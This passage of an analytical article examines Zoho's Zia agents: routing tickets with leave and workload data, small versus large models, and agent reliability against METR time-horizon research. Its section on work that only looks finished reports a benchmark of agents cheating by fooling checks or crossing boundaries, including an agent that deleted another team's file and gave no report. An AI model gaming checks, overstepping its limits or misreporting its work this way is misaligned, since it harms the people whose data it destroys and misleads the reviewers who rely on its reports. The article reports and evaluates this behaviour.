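Annand and Randall describe what is probably the same case in more detail, though they don't name the organization. It had deployed AI to assign tickets in Zoho Desk. The AI needed data on which staff were on leave or already had too much work, but that data was in other systems, along with reporting lines, escalation rules and the response times promised to customers.

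A model might correctly recognise that a ticket is about a data protection clause and assign it to the lawyer who handles data protection, but if she is away for two weeks, the ticket will sit in her queue until she returns. A more capable model would make the same mistake, because the ticket doesn't include her holiday dates. An agent that can check the leave calendar can choose a colleague instead, and if it can also see workloads, it can avoid the colleague who already has 30 tickets.

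Zoho improved its ticket routing this way, according to Frost & Sullivan, who give no figures. Ramamoorthy had told SecurityBrief Australia that productivity across the help desk rose by 20 to 30%, "nothing more than that". His example was a support worker who answers 12 tickets a day instead of 10. A gain this modest is more believable, but the figure doesn't separate the effect of better routing from that of other AI features. It also counts every ticket answered, whether or not the answer was correct, and correctness matters a good deal for legal questions.

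Ramamoorthy also told Ghatak that the "final miles plumbing" for legal and product support took quite a while, even though Zoho owned the entire platform. It would probably take longer for a customer whose leave records are in another company's software. Zoho sells both the HR system and the help desk, so it benefits if customers believe this, but the holiday example shows that the point is sound.

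Another Zoho executive goes further in SMB Group's *Building AI That Works for Business*, saying that context from business applications "automatically lessens hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact). Context helps when the model would otherwise have to guess, but the model may still use the wrong record. And if the lawyer forgot to enter her leave, the agent will assign her the ticket anyway.

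### Releasing features slowly and routing tasks

Ramamoorthy told Ghatak that Zoho was releasing its language models in phases to avoid inappropriate or inaccurate output. The company tested them with its own staff and pilot customers, and started with features that need no written prompt, such as a "summarize" button. That is a sensible place to start, because a button limits what people can ask for and a reader who doubts a summary can check the original.

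Zoho also sends each task to a model of suitable size. In his examples, a model with 1.3 billion parameters might be enough to summarise a paragraph, while a customer support email might need 7 billion. If the user gives the result a thumbs down, Zoho can run the task again on a more capable model.

This works well for drafts but much less well for agents that act, since a second attempt can't recall an email that a customer has already read. An agent that runs overnight may have no user to give it a thumbs down.

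### Letting other software do the diagnosis

For IT operations, Ramamoorthy favours a design in which the language model does very little. Annand and Randall describe several layers. A knowledge graph, which maps how systems depend on each other, supplies the context. Anomaly detectors flag unusual behaviour and help find its cause, and forecasting models anticipate problems. The system uses a small language model only at the end, to explain the findings in a way that a less experienced engineer can follow.

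For example, suppose a database that normally responds in 40 milliseconds starts taking 900. The anomaly detector flags the change. The knowledge graph shows that the payroll program depends on this database, and a forecast suggests that the disk will be full by 6 p.m. The language model then writes that payroll is slow because its database is running out of space. If the model gets the explanation wrong, the engineer can check it against the measurements.

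Ramamoorthy argues that this reduces hallucinations, and he is probably right, since the model has less to make up. But other errors remain. For example, if payroll moved to a different server last month and the graph still shows the old one, the model will clearly explain the wrong problem.

Much of the design's reliability also comes from not letting the language model choose the steps, which means the design isn't an agent in the usual sense. ManageEngine's Rajesh Ganesan seems to give language models a larger role. According to Techstrong TV's summary, he calls for small language models trained to sort alerts and find root causes. Ramamoorthy's design leaves that work to other software.

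### Are small models good enough?

Both men prefer small models, partly because of cost. Small models need less computing power and training data. Ramamoorthy told SecurityBrief Australia that nobody needs a large language model to detect an anomaly or find the best time to contact a customer. He also told Ghatak that models under 7 billion parameters can handle around 80% of business uses.

According to Annand and Randall, he also considers smaller models easier to explain. This is convincing for a spam filter that scores a message on things like the age of the sender's domain and the structure of the links, because an engineer can see which of these raised the score. It is much less convincing for a language model with 7 billion parameters, because nobody can read through the parameters and find out why the model recommended a refund.

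Ramamoorthy acknowledged to Arabian Reseller that highly specialised models built with traditional machine learning don't work well beyond their training data. For example, an anomaly detector trained on one office's network may raise alarms all day after a merger. He said that language models adapt better and that even some with 50 million parameters had begun to show this ability, but he didn't name any.

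His most important concession was that "larger models still reason better", which he made when Ghatak asked about the difficulty small models have with reasoning. He said Zoho was exploring models of up to 100 billion parameters and investing in "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of a large model for each piece of text, so they cost less to run.

That concession matters more for agents than for most other uses. His examples of work for small models are summarising customer notes and drafting internal emails, where the model is given the text and a person reads the result. An agent has to decide repeatedly what to do next. Under the same assumptions as the table, a model that gets 95% of steps right completes a ten-step job 60% of the time, and one that gets 99% right completes it 90% of the time. If staff have to repair four jobs in ten, the cheaper model could easily cost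 more overall.

His case for small models is strong for single, well-defined tasks but rather weak for agents that plan long jobs. Zoho's product partly addresses this by letting customers connect larger outside models.

### What agents could do by late 2026

Models have improved a lot since Ramamoorthy gave his accuracy figure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon," the length of tasks it completes 50% of the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had reached 27 hours by November 2026, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

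This is hard to reconcile with a success rate of only 90% per step. At that rate, an agent that never recovered from a mistake would complete a task of 100 independent steps about once in 38,000 attempts. To succeed half the time, it would need to get 99.3% of steps right. The best agents must therefore make far fewer mistakes per step or correct many of them, and probably do both.

The exact horizon is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's earlier work, reports that a systematic error in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that applied to the 27 hours, the true figure could be as low as 12 hours, which is still a large improvement on one hour.

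How long a short task takes a person is also a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people half an hour were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Much help desk work falls in that range, so a company can't assume that an agent will manage a job just because a person can do it quickly.

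A single accuracy figure is no more useful for real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete tasks from OpenAI's own researchers without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

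Ramamoorthy's advice to look for work where 80% is enough holds up better than his claim about the models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that agents do much worse on messy real work than benchmarks suggest. His ratios imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks that would take a person about 12 minutes. Some of the longer tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse than they are. Even so, a company that needs 80% success should choose much shorter jobs than the 27-hour figure suggests.

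Agents are also weaker where the work calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding whether an angry customer deserves an exception to the refund policy is probably closer to designing evaluations than to writing a program that can be tested by running it.

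### When the work only looks finished

An accuracy figure also doesn't show whether anyone will notice the errors. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes fooling whatever checks the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

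Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The margins of error are wide, but not nearly wide enough to explain that gap. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

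This supports Ramamoorthy's caution, but for a reason he doesn't give. He talks about models being wrong, which a reviewer can often spot. But the storage agent did free up the space, so a reviewer who checked only the free space would have approved its work. If a reviewer caught one in five errors instead of four in five, the refund agent with 90% reliable steps would succeed 66% of the time instead of 90%.

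The results don't show that small models cheat more. Flash is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models, but xAI's flagship Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs. A company that picks a model for its price should separately check how often the model cheats.

### How well Zia Agents do

METR tests leading models mostly on software and AI research, and Gray Swan uses its own scenarios. Neither tests Zia Agents. A Zia agent may do better than the models in these tests because its job is narrower, or worse because its model is weaker. Zoho's help page for the Support Specialist lists GPT-4o Mini, which is more than two years old.

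Zoho and its partners say little about accuracy. Dell's article mentions the agent that estimates the chance of winning a sale, but not how often its estimates prove right. When Ghatak asked how customers measure success, Ramamoorthy said the best metric so far was usage, which had roughly doubled to more than 16 billion requests a month in 2025. That figure covers all of Zoho's AI services and counts requests whether or not the answers were right, so wrong answers may raise it if users ask again.

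A customer could get better evidence in about a week by having the agent draft replies to 200 old tickets without sending them. Experienced staff would mark these drafts mixed with colleagues' replies, without knowing who wrote each one. If the agent got 80% right, its true rate on similar tickets would probably be between about 74% and 86%. Comparing its score with the colleagues' score would show whether the agent did any worse than staff.
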